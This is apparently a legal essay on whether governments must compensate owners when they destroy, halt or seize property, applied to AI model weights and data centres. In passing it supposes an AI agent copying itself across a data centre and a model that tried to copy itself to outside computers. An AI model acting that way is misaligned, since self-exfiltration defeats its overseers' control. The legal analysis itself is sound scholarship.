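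In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to give the family more. Justice Stone reasoned that Virginia could not save both the cedars and the orchards. Doing nothing would have been "none the less a choice", because the apple growers would have lost their crops. Virginians had invested many millions of dollars in orchards, while hardly anyone traded in cedar. Stone concluded that a state that has to choose between two kinds of property may save the one it considers more valuable to the public.

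*Miller* is hard to reconcile with *Mugler* because the cedar owners had done nothing wrong and had broken no earlier rule by keeping their trees. Red cedars are native to Virginia, and the rust caused little trouble until farmers began growing apples on a large scale in the late nineteenth century. Stone could have said that the trees were a common-law nuisance, but he declined to decide the point. Without that finding, the decision seems to let a state destroy one person's harmless property to help a richer neighbour.

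Fischel nevertheless thinks the Court was right. He found that people in farming districts already expected the less valuable crop to give way. The 1914 law originally paid cedar owners from a tax on apple trees, but landowners whose cedars were mostly worth more as timber began making opportunistic claims, and the growers resisted. West Virginia had a nearly identical law, and its courts did allow compensation for lost property value. The sums were so small that, in Fischel's view, working them out cost more than they were worth. That argument is reasonable for wild cedars, but it doesn't apply to model weights that cost billions of dollars to produce.

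### How *Lucas* narrowed the exception

In *Lucas*, a dispute over two beachfront lots, South Carolina relied on these old cases and argued that building there would harm the coast. Justice Scalia thought almost any restriction could be described as preventing harm. A building ban can be described as protecting a beach from harm or as giving the public a nicer beach, and the difference is "often in the eye of the beholder".

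Justice Scalia asked whether the state's existing law of property and nuisance already prohibited the use. If it did, the owner never had a right to that use and the state owes nothing. Lawyers call these existing limits "background principles". Scalia gave the example of a nuclear power plant built on an earthquake fault. The state can order the owner to remove it without compensation, even if the land has no other productive use.

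*Lucas* didn't overrule the earlier cases. Mugler's building kept up to a quarter of its value and Hadacheck's land about 7%, so the total-loss rule would not have helped either owner. Virginia would have more trouble winning *Miller* today because the state destroyed the trees themselves. Since *Horne*, a court might regard that as a physical taking that requires payment unless a background principle excuses it, and Virginia had no old rule against keeping a cedar.

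In *Cedar Point*, the case about union organisers on farms, the Supreme Court confirmed that background principles also limit claims for physical takings. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a government doesn't commit a taking, for example, when it makes an owner abate a nuisance, or when officials enter property to avert an imminent disaster, make an arrest or carry out a lawful search. In *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, the law professor Thomas Merrill (2025) complains that the Court has never explained what these examples have in common. He quotes another scholar, Dan Farber, who predicts that the exceptions will defeat more landowners than the main ruling helps.

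For an AI model, the most useful background principle would be public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with public health or safety. It could well apply to a company that let its model give out working instructions for making a pathogen. It probably would not apply just because a model was more capable than regulators were comfortable with, so the government would need a statute in that case.

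### The bump-stock ban

The best recent test of the exception involves bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with them to kill dozens of people in October 2017, the Justice Department issued a rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns, which federal law already banned. Owners had to destroy or surrender the devices, and some sued for compensation (*McCutchen v. United States*, 2021, Justia).

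The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the suit because the rule protected public safety and was therefore an exercise of the police power. On appeal, the Federal Circuit reached the same result for a different reason. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the owners accepted for the purposes of their claim that the rule was valid. The judges reasoned that, if it was valid, people had bought bump stocks subject to the existing ban on machine guns and to the agency's power to decide what that ban covered. The owners had therefore never had a secure right to keep the devices.

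Judge Wallach agreed with the result but objected to this reasoning. In his separate opinion, which the Fed Circuit Blog (2021) excerpts, he worried that applying *Lucas* to dangerous weapons might give them protections that courts had mostly reserved for land. He would have relied on the police power alone.

In June 2024, in *Garland v. Cargill*, the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns and that the agency had no authority to ban them. This removed the basis of the Federal Circuit's decision, because the limit it had found in the owners' title had never existed. Bump-stock owners then persuaded the Court of Federal Claims to revive a suit, and added a claim that the government had taken something from them without legal authority, known as an illegal exaction. The court has since accepted that an order to destroy the devices can support a claim for a physical taking,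 though the owners may still not be paid.

The usual remedy for an unlawful order is to have a judge set it aside, but that did not help people who had already destroyed their property. A company that deleted its only copies of a model under an order later found unlawful would have the same problem.

*McCutchen* also gives legislators a reason to act early. If a valid statute already forbids keeping a model with certain abilities, a company that later trains one will struggle to claim that it had a right to keep it. A ban that Congress passes after training is easier to challenge. It is still unclear how far statutes can become background principles.

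### Losing property to someone else's crime

A state can also take property without paying through forfeiture, even if the owner isn't at fault. In *Bennis v. Michigan*, Detroit police had caught a man with a prostitute in a car he owned jointly with his wife, Tina Bennis. A Michigan court ordered the car forfeited as a public nuisance, although she had known nothing about the crime.

The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture by five votes to four and, because it was lawful, rejected her claim for compensation. The Court relied on a long line of cases in which owners lost property because of what other people did with it. In one, a leasing company lost a yacht after police found that the customer had marijuana on board.

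Under the rule in the yacht case, the Takings Clause probably wouldn't stop a state from confiscating servers that a company had rented to a customer who used them for fraud. Legislatures have softened the rule, and since 2000 most federal forfeiture laws have given innocent owners a defence. The Supreme Court may soften it too. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), it let officials seize cars without a prior hearing, but Merrill says five Justices expressed strong concern about civil forfeiture. He suggests that when police departments use forfeiture to fund themselves, they are taking property for public use and should have to pay.

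Forfeiture still requires a connection to a breach of the law, so it would be of little help to a state acting against a company whose model had only produced alarming results in a safety test.

### Four explanations, tested on the cedars

Joseph Sax proposed an influential explanation in 1964. He argued that a government should pay when it acts as an enterprise, acquiring resources for its own operations, such as land for an army base, but needn't pay when it acts as an arbiter, settling a conflict between private parties. The cedars fit this theory easily, because Virginia didn't want the trees or the land and was only settling a dispute between neighbours. The gold mines are harder to classify, because the government was deciding which mines would get scarce workers but was also fighting a war that needed copper. Sax later revised the theory.

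Richard Epstein, whose criticism of the existing law Scalia cited in *Lucas*, would let governments do much less without paying. In his 1985 book *Takings*, he argues that a government has no greater rights against an owner than the citizens it represents have. Citizens could sue to stop a nuisance, so the government can stop one without paying, but it owes compensation for most other restrictions. The cedar owners have a good claim under this test. The spores did drift onto other people's land, as smoke does, but the trees grew wild and the apple growers had introduced a vulnerable crop. The theory gives owners strong protection, but it would make a great deal of ordinary regulation unaffordable, and courts have never adopted it in full.

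Merrill thinks the words "taken for public use" identify the takings that require payment, namely those in which the government wants to use the property in some public project. Most lawyers read the words as a limit on the purposes for which a government may take property. On his reading, no payment is due when inspectors destroy rotten meat, because they aren't using it for anything. Virginia owed nothing for the cedars for the same reason.

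This is the neatest of the theories, but it has trouble with the cedar case. Merrill accepts that a government has to pay when it demolishes buildings to clear the approach to a runway, because the cleared space is part of the airport project. Virginia cleared trees so that orchards could thrive. The only obvious reason to call the first a public use of the property but not the second is that the trees were a source of disease. That reason relies on the distinction between preventing harm and providing benefits, which Scalia distrusted.

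Davidson and Mulvaney (2025), in *Per Se Non-Takings*, doubt that any single principle can explain all the cases. They divide them into two groups. In the first, the law says that the owner never had the right in question, as with nuisances. They put the abolition of slavery in this group, because the law stopped recognising a claim to own people and did not compensate those who had held it. In the second, the owner clearly had a right but some public need overrides it, as in emergencies, law enforcement and national security. *Miller* could go in either group. Virginia called the cedars a nuisance, which suggests that nobody had a right to keep them, but Stone's reasoning about the greater value of apples suggests that the owners had a right and lost it to a more important interest. This ambiguity fits Davidson and Mulvaney's argument that firm rules only move the dispute about fairness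 elsewhere, and that judges can't avoid weighing what the public needs.

The theories would also lead to different results for an order to delete a dangerous AI model. Sax's original test favours the government unless it is making way for its own model. Epstein's would require proof that the company was threatening other people in a way they could have sued to prevent. Merrill's basic rule favours the government because deleting a model doesn't involve using it. To guard against abuse, however, he suggests treating a restriction as a taking unless it is connected to the harm and roughly proportionate to it. Deleting weights that could have been kept safely in a vault might fail that test.

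### Is an AI model more like infected cattle or a car?

Some things, such as putrid food and infected cattle, are dangerous whatever their owner intends. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a Chicago cold-storage business until it handed over supposedly putrid chicken for destruction. Even Mugler's lawyer conceded that a state could ban the manufacture of dynamite, which he described as dangerous by nature. But a car is dangerous mainly when someone drives it badly, so states license drivers and punish reckless ones rather than destroy cars as a precaution.

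Most AI models are closer to cars. A model that could help someone plan an attack may be used almost entirely for writing software and answering emails, and the company that runs it can block dangerous requests, refuse suspicious customers or switch it off. The government can order any of these measures with little risk of having to pay. Deletion is harder to defend because it also ends all the model's harmless uses, which was Field's objection to destroying the bottles and glasses in Kansas.

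The comparison with cars fails once the company loses control of the weights. Whoever has a copy can try to remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Bump stocks are a better comparison for a model that thieves are likely to steal. A bump stock does nothing until someone fits it to a rifle, but misuse is so easy and so deadly that a legislature could reasonably ban possession. A model that had already tried to copy itself to outside computers would be more like infected cattle, since merely keeping it would carry a risk. The government's case for deleting a model without paying therefore depends on how strong its evidence is that secure storage wouldn't work.

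The company may reply that nobody knew of the danger when it invested its money. A similar argument failed in *Mugler* and *Hadacheck*. Both men had built lawful businesses, but the Court held that they had no right to expect the law to stay the same. *Lucas* is more favorable to owners, but it helps them less than one might expect when the danger is real. Scalia wrote that "changed circumstances or new knowledge" can make a long-accepted use unlawful. The owner of the nuclear plant bears the loss even if it did not know about the fault.

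A company that trained a model in good faith, and then discovered that the model could design a pathogen, would probably get no compensation if the government banned it. The company would have a stronger claim if only the politics had changed and not the facts, for example if Congress outlawed a type of model that regulators had tested and approved a year earlier. Under *Lucas*, letting similar owners continue a use is also evidence that the use was lawful. A government that banned one company's model but let rivals keep running equally capable models would find it harder to argue that the banned model had been a nuisance all along.

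## Must a government pay for what it destroys in a peacetime emergency?

Firefighters may pull down a house in the path of a fire to save the rest of the street, even though the house is not a nuisance and its owner has done nothing wrong. US law has traditionally let them do this without paying the owner, under a common-law rule called public necessity. The rule is least controversial when the house was about to burn anyway. Federal appeals courts disagree about how far it extends beyond that, mostly in cases where police wrecked an innocent person's property to catch a fugitive. So far none has ordered compensation under the federal Takings Clause in such a case.

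For AI, the rule matters most when officials destroy property that doesn't belong to the dangerous system's owner. Suppose a customer's AI agent starts copying itself across a rented data centre, and the only quick way to stop it is to wipe every drive in the building. Most of the drives hold the work of businesses with no connection to the agent. Those businesses weren't keeping a nuisance, so a government that didn't want to pay them would have to rely on necessity.

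### The Lord Mayor's forty houses

In *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court denied compensation to the owner of flour that the authorities had removed during the Revolutionary War to keep it from the British army. The court retold a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666. The Lord Mayor would not order the demolition of forty wooden houses in the fire's path, or the removal of furniture belonging to lawyers who were out of town, because he feared the owners would sue him for trespass. According to the story, half the city burned as a result.

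American judges have relied on *Sparhawk* ever since, but its story about the Lord Mayor supports less than they have concluded from it. He was worried about his own liability. A law protecting him from lawsuits would have been enough to get the houses pulled down, and the city could still have paid the owners afterwards.

The Supreme Court applied the rule to a fire in *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879). Firefighters had destroyed a building to stop the great Boston fire of 1872 from spreading. A Massachusetts statute compensated some owners, but only if particular officers had jointly ordered the demolition, which had not happened here. The common law therefore applied. It allowed anyone to destroy property "in cases of actual necessity" to stop a fire, and gave the owner no remedy. *Bowditch* interpreted Massachusetts law and not the Takings Clause, but later courts have relied on it in takings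 cases, including *United States v. Caltex* (1952), about oil facilities that the US Army destroyed ahead of an invasion.

The rule applies only when the danger is imminent, so a town can't rely on it to clear a row of houses in spring because fires are common in summer. Officials must also need to destroy the property, although it is unclear whether a reasonable belief that they need to is enough. *Bowditch* refers to actual necessity, while the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law that judges often follow, accepts a reasonable belief.

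In the classic cases, the property would also probably have been lost anyway, which greatly reduced its value. Compensation normally depends on market value at the time of the taking. If a building worth $1 million in ordinary times has only a 5% chance of surviving a fire two doors away, a buyer who knew the odds would pay about $50,000 for it. If firefighters blow it up and the city pays nothing, the owner loses $50,000 because of the city and the rest because of the fire. But if the building had a 60% chance of surviving, the owner would lose $600,000 because of the city.

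If property was doomed, there is good reason to pay very little for it, and ordinary valuation already gives that result without a special exception for emergencies. In the data-centre example, drives that the agent was already overwriting would be worth almost nothing, while drives it might never have reached would be worth nearly their full value. The necessity rule would make a real difference to the owners of those unreached drives.

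### Who pays when police destroy an innocent person's home?

In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), the Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, held that police who act under the police power don't commit a taking. Police in Colorado had chased a shoplifting suspect into the home of an uninvolved family. He shot at them, and they responded with so much force that the house became uninhabitable and the family had to demolish it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020 (SCOTUSblog, *Lech v. Jackson*, 2020).

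#### Vicki Baker's house

The best-known case began in McKinney, Texas, in July 2020, when an armed fugitive arrived with a kidnapped 15-year-old girl at a house that Vicki Baker was preparing to sell. Baker's daughter recognised him, made an excuse to leave and raised the alarm. The fugitive later released the girl but stayed in the attic and told police that he planned to have a shootout with them. The police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the front and garage doors and flattened the fence with an armoured vehicle. They then entered and found that he had killed himself.

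The operation caused about $50,000 of damage. It ruined floors, plumbing and nearly all of Baker's belongings, and left her dog blind and deaf. Home insurance generally excludes damage caused by the government, and her insurer would not pay for what the police had done. The city also refused to pay. Baker sued, and a jury awarded her $59,656.59.

The Fifth Circuit reversed the award in 2023. It rejected the city's argument that the Takings Clause never applies to the police power, but it found a narrower exception in history and precedent. Under this exception, a government owes nothing for damage that was "objectively necessary" to protect people from immediate danger during an active emergency. Baker lost under this test because she had always agreed that the police acted properly.

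In November 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. In a statement joined by Justice Gorsuch, Justice Sotomayor (2024, *Baker v. City of McKinney*) called the question important and unresolved. She pointed out that the city would certainly have had to pay if it had demolished the house to build a park. She thought that *Bowditch* and *Caltex* suggested an exception to the duty to pay, at least for property whose destruction was inevitable. She described Baker's loss as "necessary, but not inevitable" and left open whether the exception covered it.

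Baker eventually won under state law. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (May 2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld the jury's award under the Texas constitution, which requires compensation for property "taken, damaged, or destroyed". The judges followed *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), in which police had destroyed a house while trying to recapture three escaped convicts. The Texas Supreme Court held in that case that innocent owners were entitled to compensation, without holding that the police had been wrong to destroy the house. It also held that a city needs a stronger reason than convenience to avoid paying, such as war, riot or disease.

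#### Other courts, other reasons

*Slaybaugh v. Rutherford County* (2024) arose after police fired about 35 tear gas canisters into a couple's home to drive out their son, a murder suspect. The Sixth Circuit doubted that the police power was a complete defence and did not rely on necessity either. It held that the common law has always let officers use reasonable force to enter property for a lawful arrest, so an owner's rights never included a right to be free of such damage. That reasoning could cover agents who break down a data centre's doors to arrest someone, but it would be hard to extend to wiping drives, because a computer program can't be arrested.

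In *Yawn v. Dorchester County* (2021), a South Carolina county sprayed insecticide from the air to kill mosquitoes after cases of the Zika virus. The county had announced the spraying, but the news did not reach the Yawns, who kept bees and later found heaps of them dead around the hives. The Fourth Circuit held that government action under the police power can be a taking, but only if the government intended the damage or could have foreseen it. The county did not intend the bees' deaths and could not have foreseen them, so there was no taking. Officials who wipe a building full of drives, by contrast, know what they are destroying, so this test would help the drives' owners.

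The most detailed recent ruling concerns a print shop in Los Angeles. In August 2022 a fugitive with a gun threw the owner, Carlos Pena, out the front door and barricaded himself inside. After 13 hours, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, roof and windows, then found that the man had escaped. Pena put the damage at more than $60,000. Judges Bennett and Friedland (2025), in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles*, agreed that the city owed him nothing. Bennett's majority opinion for the Ninth Circuit adopted the Fifth Circuit's necessity exception, while Friedland preferred the Sixth Circuit's reasoning about arrests.

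Amy Hadley's case is the closest parallel to an AI regulator acting on bad evidence. In June 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, wrongly concluded that a fugitive had used the internet connection at her home. According to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026), they fired 30 tear gas canisters into the house, smashed windows and punched holes in the walls while looking for a man who had never been there. The damage came to at least $16,000, and insurance covered only part of it. The Seventh Circuit rejected her takings claim because it treats property destroyed under the police power as outside the Takings Clause, whether or not the police were right.

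On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear either Pena's or Hadley's appeal, according to its *Order List* (2026). The same day, it also refused to hear an appeal by Chicago drivers whose cars the city had seized over unpaid parking tickets without crediting the cars' value against the debt. Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, had "serious concerns" about the Seventh Circuit's use of the police power to justify the city's actions, but she wanted lower courts to consider the issue further first.

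The Federal Circuit is the most important appeals court for claims against the federal government, but judges disagree about what its rule is. Sotomayor grouped it with the Seventh Circuit because of *AmeriSource*, the case about medicines that expired while prosecutors held them as evidence. Bennett grouped it with the courts that reject a blanket exception, because the Federal Circuit held in 2006 that a government can't escape the clause just by invoking the police power. A later case, *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), is more useful to innocent owners than either decision. The Forest Service had burned a company's timber to stop wildfires from spreading. The Federal Circuit let the company's claim proceed because the necessity defence requires an actual emergency and an imminent danger, and the government had not yet proved either. The businesses in the data centre would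 rely heavily on that case.

### How good is the case for the exception?

The best defence of the exception is Bennett's opinion in *Pena*. He looked for examples from around 1791, when the states ratified the Takings Clause, where an American government had to pay for property it had destroyed out of necessity to protect the public. He found none, and the Supreme Court has treated such a lack of examples as strong evidence. He also quoted Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whom the founders read, who warned that a state that compensated every such loss would soon exhaust its finances.

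Smith (2025), by contrast, argues in *Take in Case of Emergency* that the original meaning of the Takings Clause contains no general exception for necessity, and that the government is excused from paying only in narrow circumstances. He also objects to how widely courts and scholars have invoked necessity, using it to justify measures as varied as limiting climate change and opening more public restrooms. The same justification could easily be extended to measures against catastrophic risk from AI.

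The historical evidence is thinner than Bennett's opinion suggests. The Takings Clause at first bound only the federal government, which had no city police forces and rarely pulled down houses, so the lack of early claims is not very surprising. *Sparhawk* was a state case about a war, decided before the clause existed. English law offers some support to both sides. A 1606 ruling let the king's men dig on private land for saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, but required them to leave the land as good as they found it. The same report contains a remark, which *Bowditch* quotes, that people may pull down a house to save a town without being liable.

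Vattel's view also only partly supports the city. He thought a state should pay for damage it did "deliberately and by way of precaution", and excused it only for losses caused by necessity and accident. Bennett put the damage to the print shop in the second group. That is hard to accept, because the officers deliberately fired dozens of canisters through a wall. On Vattel's test, a government that destroyed computers because of what an AI might do next would probably have to pay for them.

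Baker's lawyers raised a more basic problem with the Fifth Circuit's rule. If police destroy two neighbouring houses but needed to destroy only one, the owner of the house destroyed by mistake can claim compensation, while the neighbour, who suffered the same loss, gets nothing. The rule also leaves few cases for the Takings Clause to cover. The clause is supposed to apply to lawful and justified acts, which the rule exempts, and other parts of the Constitution already prohibit pointless destruction.

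The strongest practical argument for the exception is the Lord Mayor's, that officials will hesitate to act if they fear the bill. Most bills for police damage are small. *Public Benefit Private Burden* (Warren, Tiezzi and Menjou, 2026) found more than 2,700 claims for property damage by law enforcement in 222 local jurisdictions between 2015 and 2023. The median claim was for $1,260, and about one in ten was for $10,000 or more. Governments had denied 60% of the claims whose outcome could be determined. (The paper's publisher, the Institute for Justice, represents Baker and Pena.) Paying claims like these would not exhaust public finances, as Vattel warned compensation could. His warning has more force for a large data centre, because wiping one could cost its customers far more, but larger losses also make it more unfair to leave them with whoever happened to rent space in the building.

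In *Evaluating Emergency Takings*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, the property lawyer Robert Thomas proposes replacing the present rules. He argues that emergencies don't give a government any extra power, and that its good reasons for acting shouldn't decide whether it has taken property. Judges should first use the *Penn Central* factors to assess how badly the measure hurt the owner. The government could then plead necessity as a defence, but it would have to prove that the measure was actually needed to avert an imminent danger from the owner's use of the property, and that it went no further than it had to. Thomas claims only that this would make the analysis clearer, not that more owners would win.

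The other proposal is a balancing test that starts from *Yawn*. Judges would consider whether the government intended or could have foreseen the damage, how severe it was, what kind of property it affected and what the owner could reasonably have expected. These factors come from *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), in which water released from a federal dam had repeatedly flooded a state's forest. The test suits an innocent owner such as Baker, who had no reason to expect a severe loss that the government could foresee. But it has the same weakness as the *Penn Central* test, under which owners nearly always lose, and officials could not predict the result during an emergency.

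Thomas's proposal is better for AI emergencies, mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the government, which will usually know more than the owners about why it acted. But a strict reading of his test would leave the government without a defence against claims from the businesses in the data centre, even in a real catastrophe, because their own use of their drives posed no danger. That may well be fair, but the government would then have to pay in a situation where *Bowditch* required no compensation.

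### Acting first and holding the hearing later

Even if a government never has to pay the owner, it may have to give them a hearing. Due process ordinarily requires notice and a hearing before a government deprives anyone of property, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards.

The leading case is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of supposedly putrid chicken from a warehouse so that they could destroy it, and when the company refused, they stopped its deliveries. The company had a good argument that there was plenty of time for a hearing, since the chicken would stay in the same condition in cold storage for three months. The Supreme Court held that this didn't matter, because it was largely up to the legislature to decide whether officials had to hold a hearing before destroying bad food.

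The Court did protect the owner in another way, by allowing a suit against the people who destroyed the food. The inspectors' opinion that it was bad was not binding, so the defendants would have to persuade a jury that it had been unfit to eat.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer model for a shutdown order. A 1977 law on strip mining required federal inspectors to stop a mine at once if they found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened serious environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Interior Department had to answer within five days. The order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine, and the operator could go to court. Mining companies complained that inspectors had issued some orders by mistake. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure, reasoning that errors occur in every regulatory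 programme and that the Constitution requires a fair way to correct them rather than a guarantee against them.

Suppose that a regulator halts an AI model because tests appear to show that it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Five weeks later, outside biologists find that the testers misread the results and the instructions don't work. If a statute authorised the order and gave the company a prompt review like the one in *Hodel*, the halt was probably lawful throughout. The company would probably get no compensation for the five weeks. A short halt is very unlikely to be a taking, as the gold mine and Lake Tahoe cases show, so the government would not need to plead necessity.

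The mistake would matter much more if officials had deleted the weights on the first day. In the Seventh Circuit, the company would be in Hadley's position and would lose. The question is open in the Fifth and Ninth Circuits. Baker and Pena both conceded that the police had needed to act, so neither court had to decide what happens when officers are reasonable but wrong. Under *TrinCo* or Thomas's test, the company would have a strong claim because there was never any danger. Texas law might favor the company even more. In *Steele*, the court accepted that a city could take property for public use because of a "real or supposed" emergency, so a false alarm would not defeat the owner's claim.

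A court that does ask whether deletion was necessary will have to distinguish a danger that was real but passed from one that never existed. If firefighters demolish a house to stop a fire and the wind changes an hour later, they were still right on the facts at the time, and it would be odd to deny them the defence because of what happened afterwards. In the virus example, the danger never existed, as if the firefighters had demolished the house because someone mistook fog for smoke. Reasonable belief may be a good reason not to punish the officials, but it's a much weaker reason to make the company pay for their mistake.

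The lawsuit that the Court promised the owner in *North American Cold Storage* has also become harder to bring. Federal law now usually makes the United States the defendant instead of its officials, and it bars claims based on the officials' discretionary judgments. A decision to delete a model would very likely count as a discretionary judgment. If that barred the ordinary lawsuit, a takings claim might be the company's only way to get payment for a mistaken deletion.

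Deletion could make that claim hard to decide as well. The weights are the best evidence of whether the model was dangerous, and no one can repeat the tests once every copy is deleted. If the government has to prove the danger, as the Chicago inspectors did, it has good reason to keep a sealed copy. But if it can store a copy safely, the company will question whether the government needed to delete the others.

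## Must a government pay for what it requisitions or destroys in war?

In wartime the US government must pay for private property that it takes and uses, but not for property that its army destroys to keep it from an advancing enemy. The Supreme Court made that distinction in *Caltex*, a 1952 case about oil terminals in the Philippines. In a nearly identical case, British judges ruled that the government had to pay, but Parliament then cancelled the debt. An army might likewise want to run an AI company's model weights itself, or to delete them before a hostile state can steal them.

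### The oil terminals at Manila

Caltex and other oil companies owned terminals in the Pandacan district of Manila, with wharves, pumps, pipelines, storage tanks and a normal stock of fuel. News of Pearl Harbor reached the city on December 8, 1941, and four days later the US Army posted a control officer at the terminals. The companies kept running them but could sell very little to civilians, and the Army requisitioned much of the fuel. On December 23 the commanding general ordered his troops on the island to withdraw to the Bataan Peninsula (Vinson, 1952, *United States v. Caltex Inc*).

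On December 25 the Army's chief engineer wrote to each company that the oil deposits "are requisitioned by the U.S. Army" and that the Army would handle any destruction it thought necessary. The Army made one company's engineer a lieutenant to help prepare the demolition. Caltex's representatives insisted on a receipt for everything at their site and received a penciled one. At 5:40 p.m. on December 31, while Japanese troops were entering Manila, soldiers finished destroying the terminals so that the enemy could not use them.

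After the war the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The companies won in the Court of Claims but lost in the Supreme Court, seven to two.

The companies accepted that the Army was entitled to destroy the terminals, and argued only about payment. The Army had picked out their property deliberately, "requisitioned" it in writing and controlled it for several days, which sounded like a taking. Chief Justice Vinson gave these labels no weight. The requisition was in effect an order to leave a site that was about to blow up. He relied instead on the fact that the Army had "destroyed, not appropriated" the terminals. The government's payment for destroyed fuel is hard to reconcile with this rule, and he didn't explain it. He also reasoned that the companies would certainly have had no claim if the Army had destroyed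 the terminals only after its retreat, and he saw no reason why acting a little earlier should give them one.

Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. He wrote that the terminals were not a nuisance and that the Army had destroyed them to help win the war. He considered this as much a military use as requisitioning food or animals would have been. When one person's property is essential to the war effort, "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss." Eight years later, in *Armstrong*, the Court gave much the same reason for the Takings Clause.

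Douglas was more persuasive about use, since denying an invader a fuel depot is a military benefit like any other. Vinson's point about timing is harder to answer. By the evening of December 31 the terminals were worth very little to their owners, because the Japanese army would have captured them within hours. The companies might have got them back when US forces retook Manila in 1945, but few buyers would have paid much for that chance. But the terminals' low value justifies a small award rather than none, as it would for a building in the path of a fire.

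### Wagons, steamboats and bridges

The Court had two lines of precedent to choose from. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), a merchant named Manuel Harmony was trading in northern Mexico during the Mexican War. An American officer, David Mitchell, forced him to bring his wagons, mules and goods on a military expedition, and Harmony lost nearly all of them. A jury ordered Mitchell personally to pay him more than $90,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the award because no emergency had justified the seizure. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), the Army had requisitioned a man's steamboats during the Civil War, and the Court held that the government owed him for their use.

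The *Russell* opinion went further than the facts required. It said that in an emergency the government may seize or even destroy private property, but must then pay the owner in full. Vinson quoted this passage in a footnote and conceded that it gave the oil companies some support. He did not follow it because in both cases the Army had taken equipment for its own use.

The other line began with *United States v. Pacific Railroad* (1887). Retreating Union troops had destroyed a railway's bridges to slow the Confederate advance. The Army later rebuilt some of them and tried to charge the railway for the work. The railway won, so the Court did not need to decide whether the government owed anything for the original destruction. Justice Field still wrote that owners had to bear such losses because the "safety of the state in such cases overrides all considerations of private loss."

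The Court based its decision in *Juragua Iron Co. v. United States* (1909) on Field's remark. During the war with Spain, American soldiers in Cuba destroyed a factory that they thought contained the germs of a contagious disease. The owner was an American company, but the Court treated the factory as enemy property because it stood on enemy soil, and refused compensation.

Vinson admitted that Field, too, might have gone beyond the question before him, but held that Field's principle "is law today." The Court chose between two broad remarks, neither of which had decided the case it appeared in. Vinson left later judges some room by adding that there were no rigid rules and that each case depended on its facts.

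### Running a coal mine, bombing a factory

A government can owe compensation for taking over a business even if it changes almost nothing about how the business runs. In May 1943, during a national coal strike, President Roosevelt ordered officials to seize most of the country's coal mines. At the Pewee company's mine, they raised the American flag and put up signs marking it as government property. The company's managers kept running the mine as agents of the United States until the government returned it in October.

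The government later described this as a token seizure. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held five to four that the seizure was real, and upheld an award of $2,241.26 for the part of the mine's losses caused by government control. That award was small, but applying the same principle to an AI company could be expensive. On the reasoning in *Pewee*, a government that put its own administrator in charge of the company and told the staff to carry on as before would have taken possession of the business. It would have to pay for that, including at least the losses its own decisions caused.

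An AI company's customers would probably get no compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire production for the year, so Omnia, which had contracted to buy some of that steel at a good price, never received it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court decided that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract, not taken it. Vinson cited the case in *Caltex* as an example of a wartime loss that owners must bear themselves. A hospital that lost its AI service because the Army had commandeered the model would be in Omnia's position.

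Enemy property gets even less protection. On August 20, 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa less than two weeks earlier, and President Clinton linked the plant to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. Its owner, Salah Idris, denied this and sued the United States for $50 million.

In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit refused to consider Idris's takings claim. The judges reasoned that the Constitution leaves it to the president to decide what counts as an enemy target abroad, and that they had no standard for reviewing that decision. Idris therefore could not try to prove in that case that the president had made a mistake. If spies copied an American model onto servers in a third country and the US military destroyed the servers,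 their owner would face the same obstacle, even if it knew nothing about what was running on them. The ruling would help the government much less if it destroyed a data centre in Virginia.

### Who can order a seizure at home?

Nobody doubted the Army's authority to destroy the Manila terminals in *Caltex*. But in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided the same year (1952), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that President Truman had no authority to seize most of the country's steel mills. He had ordered his commerce secretary to take them over and keep them running during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike.

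Justice Black's majority opinion held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that Truman had neither. Commanding the armed forces abroad didn't entitle him to take over industry at home to prevent a strike. Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power in 1947 but rejected the idea. Justice Douglas, in a separate opinion, reached the same conclusion from the Takings Clause. He reasoned that only Congress can authorise or ratify a seizure because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

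Two statutes allowed seizures in 1952, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. One was Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in the US Code. It lets a president place compulsory orders for military supplies and take over the plant of a company that refuses, but the government must pay fair compensation. Congress wrote it for "articles or materials", and an AI company would argue that model weights are neither.

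The other was the Defense Production Act, which then had seven parts, called titles. Title II allowed the president to requisition materials, property and facilities for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Truman's lawyers thought its procedure for taking a plant was too slow for the crisis. Congress let Title II lapse on June 30, 1953, according to *Statement of Adam G. Levin* (2025), written testimony for a House subcommittee. The Act therefore no longer gives the president this power to seize an AI company, though people still talk about using it that way.

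#### What the Defense Production Act still allows

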